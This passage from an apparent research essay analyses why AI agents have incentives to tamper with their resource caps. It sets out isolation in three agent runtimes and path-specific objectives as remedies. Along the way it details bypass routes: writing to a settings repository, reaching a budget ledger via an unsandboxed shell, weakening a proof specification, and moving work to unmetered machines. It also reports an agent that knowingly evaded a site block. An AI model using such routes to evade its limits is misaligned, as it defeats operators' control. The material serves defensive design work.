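The experiments above didn't include policy-gradient methods, which Farquhar and colleagues used to train their language models. These methods make actions more likely when high reward follows them. If the training data record the action the agent chose, a policy-gradient agent would probably learn to avoid overrides, like agents trained with evolution strategies, because an override lowers the reward that follows.

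Two later papers apply the modified-action model to language models, though neither deals with caps. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) studies an agent that advises a group solving a puzzle, and the group may reinterpret or ignore the advice. The paper proves that direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, gives a policy that is optimal only if nobody modifies its actions.

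They then told the other group members, also language models, to acknowledge the advice but not act on it. In a card puzzle, this changed the share of fully correct solutions with the preference-trained adviser from 41.8% to 42.8%, while a score that gives partial credit fell from 83.1% to 79.4%. Ignoring this adviser therefore had a small effect, and its direction depended on the measure. An adviser trained to respond to disagreements within the group did better in both conditions, with 48.5% of solutions fully correct normally and 52.6% when the others ignored its advice. Both advisers had finished training before they were paired with partners that ignored them, so the experiment couldn't test whether training under an override teaches a model to avoid the override.

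Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, train the agent that receives the advice. They prove that standard training is generally suboptimal for this agent too, and add a penalty when its response differs from the one it would give if told that the advice won't help. They call the resulting agent "interruptible", meaning that it accepts advice that helps with the task and resists advice that doesn't. A designer would instead want a capped agent to accept a binding cap even though the cap reduces the work it can do.

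## Cutting the agent's influence on the cap

The first remedy suggested by the path rule is to cut every path from the agent's decision to the cap mechanism, so that nothing the agent does can change the stored limit, the meter's workings or the stopping rule. The path from the cap to the agent's work has to stay, because without it the cap wouldn't limit anything.

If the designer succeeds, the agent has no incentive to change the mechanism and can't change it by accident. Its resource use still affects the meter reading, so it still has a reason to use resources sparingly.

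### Tracing the writers

A designer can find the arrows by working backwards from the cap:

1. List every part of the mechanism and anything those parts depend on, such as the clock behind a time limit or the weights that turn tokens into units.
2. For each part, list everything that can write to it. This includes people, startup scripts and recovery routines as well as ordinary programs.
3. For each writer, ask whether anything the agent does can change what it writes. If something else influences the writer, ask the same about that, and continue until the trail reaches the agent or ends.
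4. Apply the path rule to the parts as a set, since a path through any one of them is enough to permit the incentive.

The third step is the easiest to end too early. Suppose only an administrator's account can write to the file that holds the limit. Every night, a script running under that account copies the limit from a settings repository, and the agent can commit to that repository as part of its ordinary work. Someone checking the file's permissions would find nothing wrong, but a path runs from the agent's decision through the repository and the script to the limit.

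An arrow is absent only if none of the agent's available actions can change the part. If the agent can guess a password one time in ten, the arrow is still there, even if the attempt is too unreliable to be worth a unit. If the password were weaker, the agent might choose to try guessing it.

### Three runtimes from 2026

A runtime is the software that runs an agent, passes its requests to models and tools, and returns the results. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that write their own tools, start child agents and save copies of their state. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is about stopping attackers from wasting an agent's tokens with padded tool results and fake errors. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon runtime in which an agent can lend part of its budget to the agents it starts.

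| | Agent libOS | Bounded Autonomy | L3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored limit | in the runtime's database | in a ledger kept by the Host, the program that manages the task | on a Git branch that the agent never writes to |
| Meter | the runtime, at each operation | the Gateway, which handles every model and tool call | the harness (the program around the model), which counts model calls |
| Stopping rule | the runtime refuses operations that don't fit the budget | the Gateway refuses model calls that it can't reserve tokens for | the harness limits model calls and refuses loans that are too large |

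The arrows below come from applying the definitions to the systems described in the three papers. The papers themselves aren't about an agent's reasons for raising its own cap.

#### Reserving use in advance

Suppose the agent has used 5 of its 6 units and starts a single call that uses 5 more. A meter that updates only when the call ends would stop the agent at 10 units, so the agent would earn 1.0 without altering the cap mechanism. Agent libOS prevents this by reserving the maximum each model call could use before the call is sent. Afterwards, the runtime replaces the reservation with the measured use. If the runtime can't determine whether the call went through and has no better measurement, it counts the maximum as used, so the agent can't save units by making the outcome of a call unclear.

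The design also removes arrows that run through copies of the agent. The runtime counts each operation against the budgets of the process that performs it and all of that process's ancestors, so a process can't get a fresh budget by starting a child. When a process starts a copy from a saved checkpoint, the runtime reserves the copy's budget from the current parent's. Tools the agent writes for itself can reach the rest of the system only through the runtime's checks.

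Zhang acknowledges that this isn't an operating-system sandbox. If the designer lets the agent use a shell or run native programs, those programs can bypass the runtime's checks without the runtime observing them. Anyone with direct access to the database can alter its records, so a path to the limit remains if the agent can start a program that reaches the database. The counters also don't measure money, because one counted model call may include several attempts to reach the provider.

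In a test of 33 tasks covering many kinds of permission, Agent libOS carried out 119 effects, none of them unauthorised. With a simple wrapper around the tools instead, 20 of 29 effects were unauthorised. Scripts chose the actions in both cases, so the test provides little evidence about an agent that searches for a way around the runtime.

#### A fixed total with adjustable parts

In Bounded Autonomy, the Host starts each run with a total of H tokens and records where every one of them is:

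$$H = S + P + A_{\text{node}} + A_{\text{ordinary}} + A_{\text{recovery}}$$

Here S is what the agent has spent and P is what the Gateway has reserved for calls in progress. The other three terms are unspent tokens: those assigned to subtasks, those not yet assigned, and those set aside for recovering from failures. A call only moves tokens between these accounts. As long as no call uses more than its reservation, total spending can't exceed H. The agent can't write to the ledger, and it has no credentials for reaching a model except through the Gateway.

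This removes the arrow from the decision to the total, but not every arrow to the smaller limits within it. When a subtask begins, the Host calculates its allowance as

$$B = (1 + \epsilon)\max(\hat{Y},\ q)$$

rounded up to a whole token. Ŷ is a fixed estimate from earlier runs, q is the most that the subtask's first request could use, and ε is a margin. With an estimate of 50,000 tokens and a margin of 10%, a first request of up to 20,000 tokens leads to an allowance of 55,000, while one of up to 80,000 leads to 88,000 if the other limits permit it. If the agent can influence the length of that request, a path runs from its decision to the allowance. The Host narrows this path by writing the notes that pass from one subtask to the next itself and limiting their length.

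An agent can also get more tokens by running out. When a subtask has used up its allowance, the Host may reopen it with tokens from the recovery pool. The size of the pool and the number of attempts are fixed for the whole run, and the Host checks several conditions first. Removing the pool would close this path, but agents completed far fewer tasks without it in tests where an attacker inserted oversized tool results (23%, compared with 64% with recovery). A designer who cares only about total use can reasonably leave both paths open. If the limit on each subtask also matters, the designer has to cut both paths or accept the incentive.

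Chen and colleagues assume that nobody compromises the Host or bypasses the Gateway. This is reasonable for studying an attacker who can only alter what the agent reads. But if a designer is worried about the agent itself, someone still has to check the arrows in the diagram that these assumptions rule out.

#### Budgets that only shrink

L3M measures budgets in "fuel", where one unit is one model call. An agent can lend fuel to the agents it starts, but can't lend more than it has left. The runtime is written in Lean, a language in which programmers can also prove properties of their code, and Eisenach and colleagues prove that for any one batch of loans

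$$\sum_i c_i + a \leq p,$$

where p is the parent's limit, $c_i$ is the limit of child i, and a is what the parent still has available. With a limit of 6, an agent could lend 2 calls to one child and 3 to another and keep 1 for itself. No way of dividing the 6 gives the group 10.

The proof doesn't cover a whole run, in which agents make further loans and get fuel back from children that have finished. The paper's proofs about the whole tree of agents also don't cover cases where a person later grants an agent more. A permission called "wild" gives the agent a more direct way to influence its cap, through a shell with no sandbox. One command from that shell could reach the ledger or the file that holds the agent's permissions, and only a review of the command could prevent this. By default, a second model reviews such commands, and a person decides if the two models can't agree.

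Another path runs through the runtime's source code, which an agent may have permission to edit. A change that breaks a proved property won't compile, but the agent could weaken the statement of the property so that the proof remains valid. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the agent control the specification.

Removing tools removes arrows from the diagram, but it also limits what the agent can do. On 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, agents scored 41.7% with a shell and 27.0% with only tools whose effects the runtime could undo or bound in advance. Most of that loss is unrelated to caps, since an agent could use a shell for its task without being able to change its budget. A designer who can store the budget on a separate machine may be able to let the agent keep its shell.

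### People and unmetered resources

If an operator reads the agent's reports and then decides how much compute it gets, a path runs from the agent's decision through the report and the operator to the cap. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem, called feedback tampering, in which an agent influences the human feedback that trains its reward function. None of L3M's technical controls apply to what an agent writes to a person. A designer can cut this path by fixing the cap before the run, or by basing it on information that the agent can't affect. But then nobody can raise a cap that turns out to be too low for the task.

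An agent with no influence on its cap can also get past it. Suppose it can spend 1 of its 6 units on getting access to another machine, where it can do 3 units of work that the meter doesn't count. It then does 5 metered units and 3 unmetered ones and earns 0.8, compared with 0.6 if it stays on its own machine. The limit, the meter and the stopping rule are unchanged. The path runs from the decision through the other machine to the work, so a test of the cap mechanism doesn't detect it.

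In all three runtimes, some work doesn't count toward the cap. A program written by an L3M agent can loop for a long time without using fuel, because it doesn't call the model. Agent libOS can't count work done by code that bypasses it. In Bounded Autonomy, tool calls that don't involve a model use no tokens, but the Gateway separately limits how many calls the agent makes, how long they take and how much text they return.

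Designers sometimes leave work unmetered on purpose. In *Agent in a Bottle*, agents have to process millions of items, and work on a local graphics processor counts towards their 10-hour limit but not their token limit. The benchmark rewards agents for moving work from the model to a program that costs less to run. On one task, extracting attributes from product listings, Claude Opus 5 kept over 95% of the score it got by answering items one at a time, at an estimated 1/889 of the cost. Such a shift defeats the cap if the designer wanted to limit total compute. In that case, the meter has to count the local work as well, or a second cap has to limit it.

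### Hiding the budget

Hiding from the agent how much of the resource it has left does not remove the incentive. This deletes an information link into the decision, but the path rule depends on the arrows leading out of the decision, which don't change. The agent in the running example observes nothing before it chooses, and it still raises its cap.

Hiding the limit can even make an agent raise its cap more often. Suppose the cap is equally likely to be 6 or 10, and the agent can spend 1 unit to make sure it is 10.

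| Cap | If the agent can see the cap | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | raises it and earns 0.9 | raises it and earns 0.9 |
| 10 | leaves it alone and earns 1.0 | raises it anyway and earns 0.9 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.90 |

An agent that can't see its cap expects 0.8 from leaving it alone and 0.9 from acting, so it always acts, even when the cap is already high enough. But when the chance of a 6-unit cap is below one in four, that agent leaves the cap alone, while an agent that can see the cap still raises it whenever it is 6. In both cases the incentive remains, because the agent would do better if its cap were certain to be 10.

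Agents also need to know their budgets in order to plan, though knowing them didn't stop many of the agents in *Agent in a Bottle* from running out. Those agents could check what remained, and their instructions warned that the run would end at either limit. Of 60 runs, 21 ended at the token limit, and in eight of those the agent hadn't delivered the required file. One agent mentioned keeping an eye on its budget, then started a script that made thousands of model calls and soon used up the rest.

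### Missed arrows

Isolation doesn't change the agent's objective. The agent still gets C/10 for its work, so the designer doesn't have to retrain it or find out what it believes. But the cap's value of control stays at 0.4, so a single arrow the designer missed is enough to restore the incentive.

*Agent in a Bottle* roughly measures how much a higher cap can improve an agent's score. It repeated the 21 runs that had ended at the token limit, this time without stopping the agents when they reached it. On a task of detecting AI-written text, Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. GPT 5.6 Sol gained only 0.074 on a task of judging search results. Chance may explain some of the differences, since these were new runs, but the results suggest that the value of control varies widely between agents and tasks. Designers could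 use similar reruns to decide which caps need the most careful isolation.

The same benchmark includes a case where a barrier left a route open. To keep agents from finding the answers online, the researchers blocked the sites they knew held the answers or models trained on them. In one of the 60 original runs, an agent found its usual source blocked and knowingly downloaded such a model from a mirror site they hadn't blocked. This barrier protected answers rather than a cap, but a designer who tries to list everything that can write to a cap can also leave something out.

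Suppose 20 programs and people can write to some part of a cap mechanism, and the designer has a 1% chance of wrongly clearing each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one arrow remains is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. In the running example, an agent that could find and use any such arrow by spending 1 unit would expect 0.57 from looking for it, which is less than the 0.6 from leaving the cap alone. But if a raise lasts for the rest of an eleven-step run, an attempt is worthwhile when it has more than a 2.5% chance of working, so an audit that is good enough for a short task could be inadequate for a long one.

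Everitt and colleagues discuss isolating or encrypting the process that produces an agent's reward, but they don't expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. The same argument applies to a cap. Proving more properties of the runtime helps only if the proofs cover the route the agent finds. L3M's proofs, for example, assume that the Linux kernel and several other programs work correctly.

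One reply is that isolation only has to hold against the systems people actually run. A barrier that would fail against some future model can still be adequate today, and a designer can replace it before deploying a stronger model. People treat most security measures this way. A cap is also relatively easy to protect, because it has few parts and the agent rarely needs to write to any of them.

The reply depends on designers knowing what their current systems can do. A new model may use an arrow that earlier models never used, even if the runtime is unchanged. So designers who rely on isolation have to search again for missed arrows whenever they change the model, not only when they change the cap.

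## Changing what the agent optimises

Isolation keeps the agent's objective the same and tries to prevent the agent from changing the cap. The second remedy changes the objective, so that the designer scores each action as if it had no effect on the cap. The real cap still limits how much work gets done, and the agent may still be able to change it.

In the running example, an agent that spends one unit on raising its cap would normally have 9 units left and earn 0.9. The new score instead uses 6, the cap the agent would have had without raising it. Subtracting the unit spent leaves 5 units, for a score of 0.5, so the agent leaves the cap alone, which scores 0.6. The 0.5 is the nested counterfactual from the test for an instrumental control incentive, which checks whether an agent gains through its cap. This remedy trains the agent on that quantity.

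### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed the general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. It is for what they call delicate state, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. One reason they give for leaving something out of a reward is a division of roles, as when a judge applies the law and ignores the political consequences. A resource cap fits this reason fairly well, because the operator decides how much compute a task should get and the agent's job is to use it well.

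To set up a path-specific objective, the designer chooses a default action, the arrows to cut, and a policy that the agent will presumably follow later. Scoring an action then takes three steps:

1. Run the model with the default action $\bar{a}$ and record the delicate variables, written $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$.
2. Run it again with the action $a$ and the same exogenous variables, but use the recorded values wherever the delicate variables affect anything else.
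3. Subtract the utility of the first run from the utility of the second.

With $\pi$ for the later policy, the score is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}},a}(\varepsilon) - \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\bar{a}}(\varepsilon).$$

The second term is the same for every action, so the designer can drop it without changing which action is best. If the default is to leave the cap alone, raising it scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and leaving it alone scores 0.

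The diagram below shows the objective for the running example. L is the real cap and C is the real work. L* is the cap under the default action, and C* is the work the agent's action would produce under L*.

```
    D ───→ L ───→ C
    │             ↑
    ├─────────────┘
    ↓
    C* ───→ U
    ↑
    L*
```

No path runs from the decision through either version of the cap to utility, so the path rule excludes an instrumental control incentive on either. The path D → C* → U remains, so the agent still has a reason to work. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this is the right diagram to test, because an agent that is optimal for the new objective acts as an ordinary agent would if the cut arrows didn't exist.

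The designer has to record the whole cap mechanism. If only the stored limit were fixed at its default in the score, the agent could still earn 0.9 by changing the meter or switching off the stopping rule. But the stop signal shouldn't be fixed, because it gives the agent a reason to save resources. In the two-part task described earlier, the concise method does better than the wordy one because it avoids a stop after the first part. With only the mechanism fixed, the concise method still scores 0.6 and the wordy one 0.3. If the wordy method were the default and the signal were fixed too, both methods would score 0.3.

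### Which cap to assume

Working out what would have happened under the default action can be difficult, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines for the delicate variables:

- **Fixed state** uses the present value. It suits variables that the designer can record and that rarely change.
- **Assumed drift** uses a rule for how the variable tends to change by itself.
- **Trusted policy** uses the values that would follow if a policy the designer trusts were in control. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.

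The choice of baseline affects how well the agent plans. In the two-step case, suppose the agent can use 2 units in step one to save results worth 3 units of work in step two. It can also use 1 unit to raise step two's cap to 10. Caps in this organisation rise by 1 unit per step on average, but the operator grants a cap of 9 to agents that send honest usage reports. The trusted policy always sends these reports, and sending them uses no compute. The last three columns show the total work that would be credited under each baseline.

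| Baseline | Assumed cap in step two | Only work | Raise the cap | Save results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | 6 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Assumed drift | 7 | 13 | 12 | 14 |
| Trusted policy | 9 | 15 | 14 | 14 |

Under every baseline, raising the cap scores one unit less than only working, because the agent uses resources on the raise and gets no credit for it. Whether the agent saves results depends on the baseline. With the fixed baseline it saves them, and if the cap becomes 9 it has little use for them and does 14 units of work instead of 15. With the trusted-policy baseline it doesn't save them, and if the cap stays at 6 it does 12 units instead of 13.

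The trusted-policy baseline also gives the agent no reason to send the reports itself, since the score uses a cap of 9 either way. A designer who wants the reports has to reward them separately or have another program send them.

The assumed cap must not depend on anything the current action affects, or the incentive returns. It also must not depend on the policy the agent is learning, because the standard proofs that training converges would no longer apply. Estimating drift from the agent's training logs would break the second rule, since the logs would include any cap increases the agent had made.

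### Planning with the present cap

Two of the remedies in the reward tampering paper are closely similar to these baselines. The first is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function (RF), which Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimisation. At step k, they change the objective from $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ to $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$, where Θ is the implemented reward function.

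A capped agent's formula never changes, so the designer has to hold the cap constant in the agent's predictions instead. In the two-step case, an agent that plans with its present cap expects 5 + 6 = 11 units if it raises the cap and 6 + 6 = 12 if it doesn't, so it leaves the cap alone. Unlike an agent with a short horizon, it still values other preparations for step two.

At step two, the agent plans again with whatever cap it then has. This can make it abandon an earlier plan, which Everitt and colleagues call time-inconsistency. They distinguish agents that take such changes into account ("TI-considering") from agents that don't ("TI-ignoring"). In their grid world of rocks and diamonds, a TI-considering agent avoids the user so that its later self will keep collecting rocks. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds, as the designers intended.

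The same difference matters for a cap. Suppose step two offers a short job, which takes 6 units and is worth 0.6, and a long job, which takes 10 units and is worth 1.0. An unfinished job is worth nothing. The operator is about to raise step two's cap from 6 to 10, and the agent can use one unit in step one to prevent this.

| Agent's assumption about its later choice | Expected utility if it allows the raise | Expected utility if it blocks the raise |
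|---|---|---|
| Later self will see a cap of 10 and start the long job (TI-considering) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |
| Later self will choose for a cap of 6 (TI-ignoring) | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |

The TI-considering agent predicts that its later self will start the long job, but it scores that job under the present cap of 6, which would stop the job before it finishes. The agent therefore blocks the operator from raising the cap. The TI-ignoring agent allows the raise, finishes the long job and earns 1.6.

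The problem in the diagram is the path D1 → L2 → D2 → C2 → U2, which runs through the cap that the later self observes. To cut this path, the designer has to hold the cap constant both in the agent's predictions about work and in what the later self is assumed to observe. A path-specific objective does both, because it uses the recorded cap everywhere. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may be TI-ignoring by nature and that some variants of Sarsa may be TI-considering.

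The paper's guarantee for TI-ignoring agents doesn't apply to caps, because it requires the reward function to be private and, as explained earlier, a binding cap can't be. Farquhar and colleagues' result does apply, because their general diagram allows the delicate state to affect everything else. The guarantee for TI-considering agents also assumes that the reward function is uninformative, meaning it reveals nothing about how the world will change. A cap may not meet this condition either, because an operator may set higher limits for harder tasks. If the operator's reaction to a changed limit would reveal how hard the task is, a TI-considering agent might try to change its limit just to see that reaction.

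A designer could also remove the cap from the agent's plans. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that plans in an imaginary world where its safety interlocks, such as a stop button, have no effect. Even if the agent expects someone to press the button soon, it has no direct incentive to spend resources on preventing this. Like the Q-learning agent described earlier, a capped agent of this kind would leave its cap alone but plan badly. It would choose the long job over the short one, reach the real cap after 6 units and earn nothing. With a cap, unlike with a stop button that nobody expects to press, it is usually better for the agent to plan using the present value than to assume there is no limit.

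### The cap under a safe policy

The other remedy from the reward tampering paper is to have the agent optimise the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed safe policy. In the grid world, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that following this policy would have given it a reward function that favours diamonds, so it collects diamonds. It can't change this reward function by avoiding the user, because the function depends on what would have happened under the safe policy.

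For a cap, the safe policy might be to work as usual and report usage honestly. The agent then plans with the cap that the operator would have set in response to that policy, as in the trusted-policy row of the earlier table. Unlike an agent that plans with its present cap, it can prepare for changes that the operator would have made anyway.

Everitt and colleagues mention three drawbacks. The calculation can take a lot of computing power. The agent may still seek more information about what would have happened, possibly in unwelcome ways such as interrogating the user. It may also ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the safe policy. A capped agent could make the same mistake. If the operator cut its cap to 3 units in response to something it had done, the agent might still plan for 6, start the short job and earn nothing. This is less serious than ignoring a correction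 to a reward function, because an agent that does that goes on pursuing the wrong goal, whereas a capped agent still stops at 3 units.

The assumed cap can be a mixture of several values. Carey describes a method called causal indifference, in which an agent optimises for a weighted mixture of two cases, one with a shutdown instruction and one without. The agent prepares for both but gains nothing by making either more likely. Carey treats this as a special case of a path-specific objective.

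A designer could score a capped agent on an equal mixture of caps of 6 and 3. Suppose the agent can do either the short job or a piecemeal job that earns 0.08 for each unit of work. With an assumed cap of 6, the short job scores 0.6 and the piecemeal job 0.48. With the mixture, the short job scores 0.3, because the agent finishes it only when the cap is 6, and the piecemeal job scores 0.36. The agent therefore chooses the piecemeal job, and it still has no reason to influence the cap.

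### Two experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in two simulations, neither of which involved a cap. In the first, an agent has to reach an ice cream. A long path always works but earns only 1, because the ice cream melts on the way. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into a river and then take the short path.

An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The researchers then treated the person's position as delicate and scored each action as if the person would stay where they were. Pushing no longer helped, so the new agent took the long path and earned 1. A corrected score that subtracted 11 for pushing would have given the ordinary agent −1 and the new agent 1. In this simple case the designers could have added that penalty, but the method is meant for cases where they don't know how to write one.

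The researchers also made the agent choose at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident. After an accidental push, the agent took the short path. Its average reward rose to 1.43, while its average corrected score fell to 0.9. The researchers argue that this flexibility is often desirable, since the person is already in the river and the long path wouldn't help them. An agent that always took the long path would have had a lower corrected score.

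The second experiment used Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulation of content recommendation, which has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A recommender scores 1 point for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Every 10 steps, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst. With ordinary scoring, this process favours recommenders that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

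The researchers treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate because they thought a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They changed the score that decides which recommenders to copy. One version used the users' original preferences, another assumed each user's favourite topic would become slightly more popular at every step, and a third simulated the preferences that would result from random recommendations.

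Over 2,000 training steps and 100 repetitions, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. The recommenders stayed about as accurate, users' loyalty changed as much as before, and training time rose by less than 15%. Krueger and colleagues' own method, which moves recommenders between groups of users, reduced drift at first but increased it later.

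None of the three versions stopped the drift. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, because users came to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders show the same topics more often, so they cause more drift whether or not they gain from it. Likewise, an agent's cap may still change after a designer removes the agent's incentive to change it.

### Counterfactuals that experiments can't identify

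A path-specific objective may require information that no experiment can provide. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem showing that this happens if a variable affected by the action lies on both a path that the objective keeps and a path that it cuts.

With a cap, the agent's progress in step one could be such a variable. It affects how much work remains for step two, and it may also affect the operator's decision about step two's cap. Only the first effect should count towards the agent's score. To score an action, the designer has to calculate the remaining work from the progress that action would produce, and the operator's decision from the progress the default action would produce. A single run can't provide both progress values.

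Effects within a single time step don't have this problem. In the running example, an experimenter can set the limit back to 6 after the agent has spent its unit, then count the work. In a simulator, the designer can also handle longer runs by repeating a run with the same random numbers and a different action. With the fixed and drift baselines, the designer assumes an answer instead of calculating it. If the assumption is wrong, the agent plans for the wrong cap, but it still has no incentive to change the real one.

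For a cap, the hard part is usually predicting how an operator would have responded, since the designer can read the stored limit directly.

The designer also has to check where the agent's scores come from. Carey describes a system that picks the action with the highest predicted reward. If the diagram treats the prediction as the system's utility, the action's effect on the future looks like a side effect, and the path rule excludes an incentive. But the system behaves exactly as it would under a diagram that permits an incentive. Suppose a program learns from real runs to predict how much work each action leads to. It will predict 9 units for raising the cap, and an agent that follows the predictions will raise it. To prevent this, the designer has to use predictions from runs in which the agent's action couldn't change the cap.

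### Side effects and slack

Removing an incentive to change the cap doesn't stop an agent from changing it by accident. Suppose the agent in the running example can use a faster tool that gets 6.5 units' worth of work out of 6 units of compute. The tool is faster partly because it skips the routine calls that the stopping rule relies on, so using it also disables enforcement. A path-specific objective scores the tool as if the rule were still on. The tool scores 0.65 and ordinary work scores 0.6, so the agent uses the tool.

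Once the rule is off, an agent that plans with the present state of the cap mechanism predicts that nothing will stop it, so it finishes all 10 units' worth of work using just over 9 units of compute. The agent in the ice cream experiment did much the same when it took the short path after an accidental push. Farquhar and colleagues had good reasons to welcome that behaviour, but a cap exists to stop an agent from using the extra compute.

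A designer could base the score on the original cap for the whole run. The agent would get no credit for work beyond the sixth unit of compute, but it would have no reason to stop, since working and idling would score the same. A small penalty for each unit used would give it a reason. The tool would still disable enforcement, which could matter if another agent shared the same stopping rule.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions with some other purpose are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. Making a user type a project's name before deleting it prevents accidents but not sabotage, while requiring a secret password helps with both. Path-specific objectives suit systems that are already hard to break by accident but easy to break on purpose.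 A cap that runs on a separate machine may qualify, but one that depends on calls from the agent's own tools probably doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues add that one example is enough to show a system is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem.

Carey's impact incentive, mentioned earlier, is designed to detect effects like the tool's. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable W, relative to a baseline policy π′, if every optimal policy π satisfies

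$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\,W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\right)\right] > c.$$

Here $W^{\pi}$ and $W^{\pi'}$ are the values of W under the two policies, δ measures the distance between them, and c is the threshold above which the designer considers the change important. Suppose W is the number of units the agent could use on a 10-unit machine, and the baseline is ordinary work. The agent could use 6 units under the baseline and 10 with the tool, a distance of 4. If the tool disabled the rule in only 30% of runs, the average distance would be 1.2, so the agent would have an impact incentive with a threshold of 1 but not 2. In both cases it has no instrumental control incentive, because its score doesn't depend on the real mechanism.

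Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue for a similarly broad notion of influence. They study AI systems that can change what their users want. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes a user's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The reason for the change doesn't matter. For example, an agent might get reward only for behaving randomly. Changing people's preferences doesn't help it get reward, but if random behaviour changes them, successful training will reliably produce that change.

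Carroll and colleagues defend this definition by arguing that accidental influence often matters. Many real settings don't appear to be stable, they argue, so researchers who remove only the direct incentive shouldn't assume that the remaining effects are mostly harmless. They cite the recommender experiment, in which preferences drifted even when the recommender gained nothing from it. The faster tool supports their argument, because its speed and its effect on enforcement have the same cause. An agent that searches for efficient tools would keep finding ones that skip the checks, even if it never got credit for the extra compute.

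However, the definition also counts changes that a designer may want. If an operator raises an agent's cap because it does good work, the agent has influenced the cap compared with doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues consider an objective that forbids any such influence. In most of their examples, the only policy it allowed was to do nothing. The objective would be less restrictive for caps, since an agent can do most tasks without affecting its cap, and it would correctly exclude the faster tool. But it would also stop the agent from doing work good enough to earn it a higher cap.

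### Compensation and penalties

A designer could instead compensate for changes to the cap, so that the agent does equally well at either level. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes this approach for shutdown, where a carefully tuned reward leaves the agent with no reason to seek or avoid being switched off. In the running example, a cap of 10 is worth 0.4 more than a cap of 6, so the designer would deduct 0.4 whenever the cap is 10. Raising the cap would then score 0.5, the same as under a path-specific objective. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a related result by Armstrong that making an agent indifferent to an event is equivalent, in a certain sense, to having it act as if the event will not happen. However, compensation leaves the path from the decision through the cap to utility in place and relies on the deduction to cancel the gain. If the designer estimates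 the gain at 0.2, raising the cap scores 0.7 and the agent raises it. The timing of the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version in which the compensation matches what the agent would expect after reaching a state where people can shut it down, and that agent may still have a reason to avoid reaching such states.

A penalty for changing the cap can also deter the agent from raising it, but may give the agent a reason to interfere with the operator. Suppose the designer deducts 0.15 for each unit by which the cap differs from 6. Raising the cap to 10 then scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the agent doesn't do it. But if the operator is about to raise the cap to 10, the agent would score only 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 by allowing it. By using one unit to stop the operator, the agent would keep the cap at 6, do 5 units of work and score 0.5. Carey explains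 that such a penalty makes an agent care about the variable, which creates an instrumental control incentive, whereas a path-specific objective would remove one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) calls this problem interference and attributes such incentives to a poor choice of baseline or of how to measure change. If the designer instead compares the cap with what it would have been had the agent done nothing, the operator's raise carries no penalty. The agent then scores 1.0 by allowing the raise and −0.1 by blocking it. Carey recommends penalties when the designer knows how a variable should behave and wants to prevent even accidental changes, as with the faster tool. Using that tool is worth only 0.05 more than ordinary work, so a penalty above 0.05 for disabling the stopping rule would lead the agent not to use the tool.

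## Checking the analysis against trained agents

The results so far predict what a trained system will do only if the system comes close to maximising the stated utility, the diagram's arrows match the actual causal relationships, and the designer has labelled the right thing as the agent.

### How close to optimal

Everitt and colleagues intend their diagrams to predict the behaviour of machine-learning systems trained to optimise an objective. Their definition of an incentive covers only optimal policies, but trained systems usually fall somewhat short of the optimum. How much this matters depends on what the agent loses by leaving its cap alone.

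In the running example, an agent that raises its cap with probability p earns 0.6 + 0.3p, which is 0.3(1 − p) less than the best possible. If its expected utility is within δ of the best, then

$$p \geq 1 - \frac{\delta}{0.3}.$$

An agent within 0.03 of the best must therefore raise its cap at least 90% of the time. If the task were worth C/1000 instead, every policy would be within 0.03 of the best, so we couldn't infer from an agent's skill whether it raises its cap.

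Language models often use budgets poorly. In *R^3-Bench* (2026), they struggled to reason well about how to divide one budget among several problems in a contest. The budget was either output tokens or, for agents with tools, actions. The agents with tools could see how many actions they had left, and the runtime blocked further actions when the budget ran out. An agent that can't judge what 6 units are worth probably can't judge what another 4 would add, so it might ignore a worthwhile increase in its cap or pursue a useless one.

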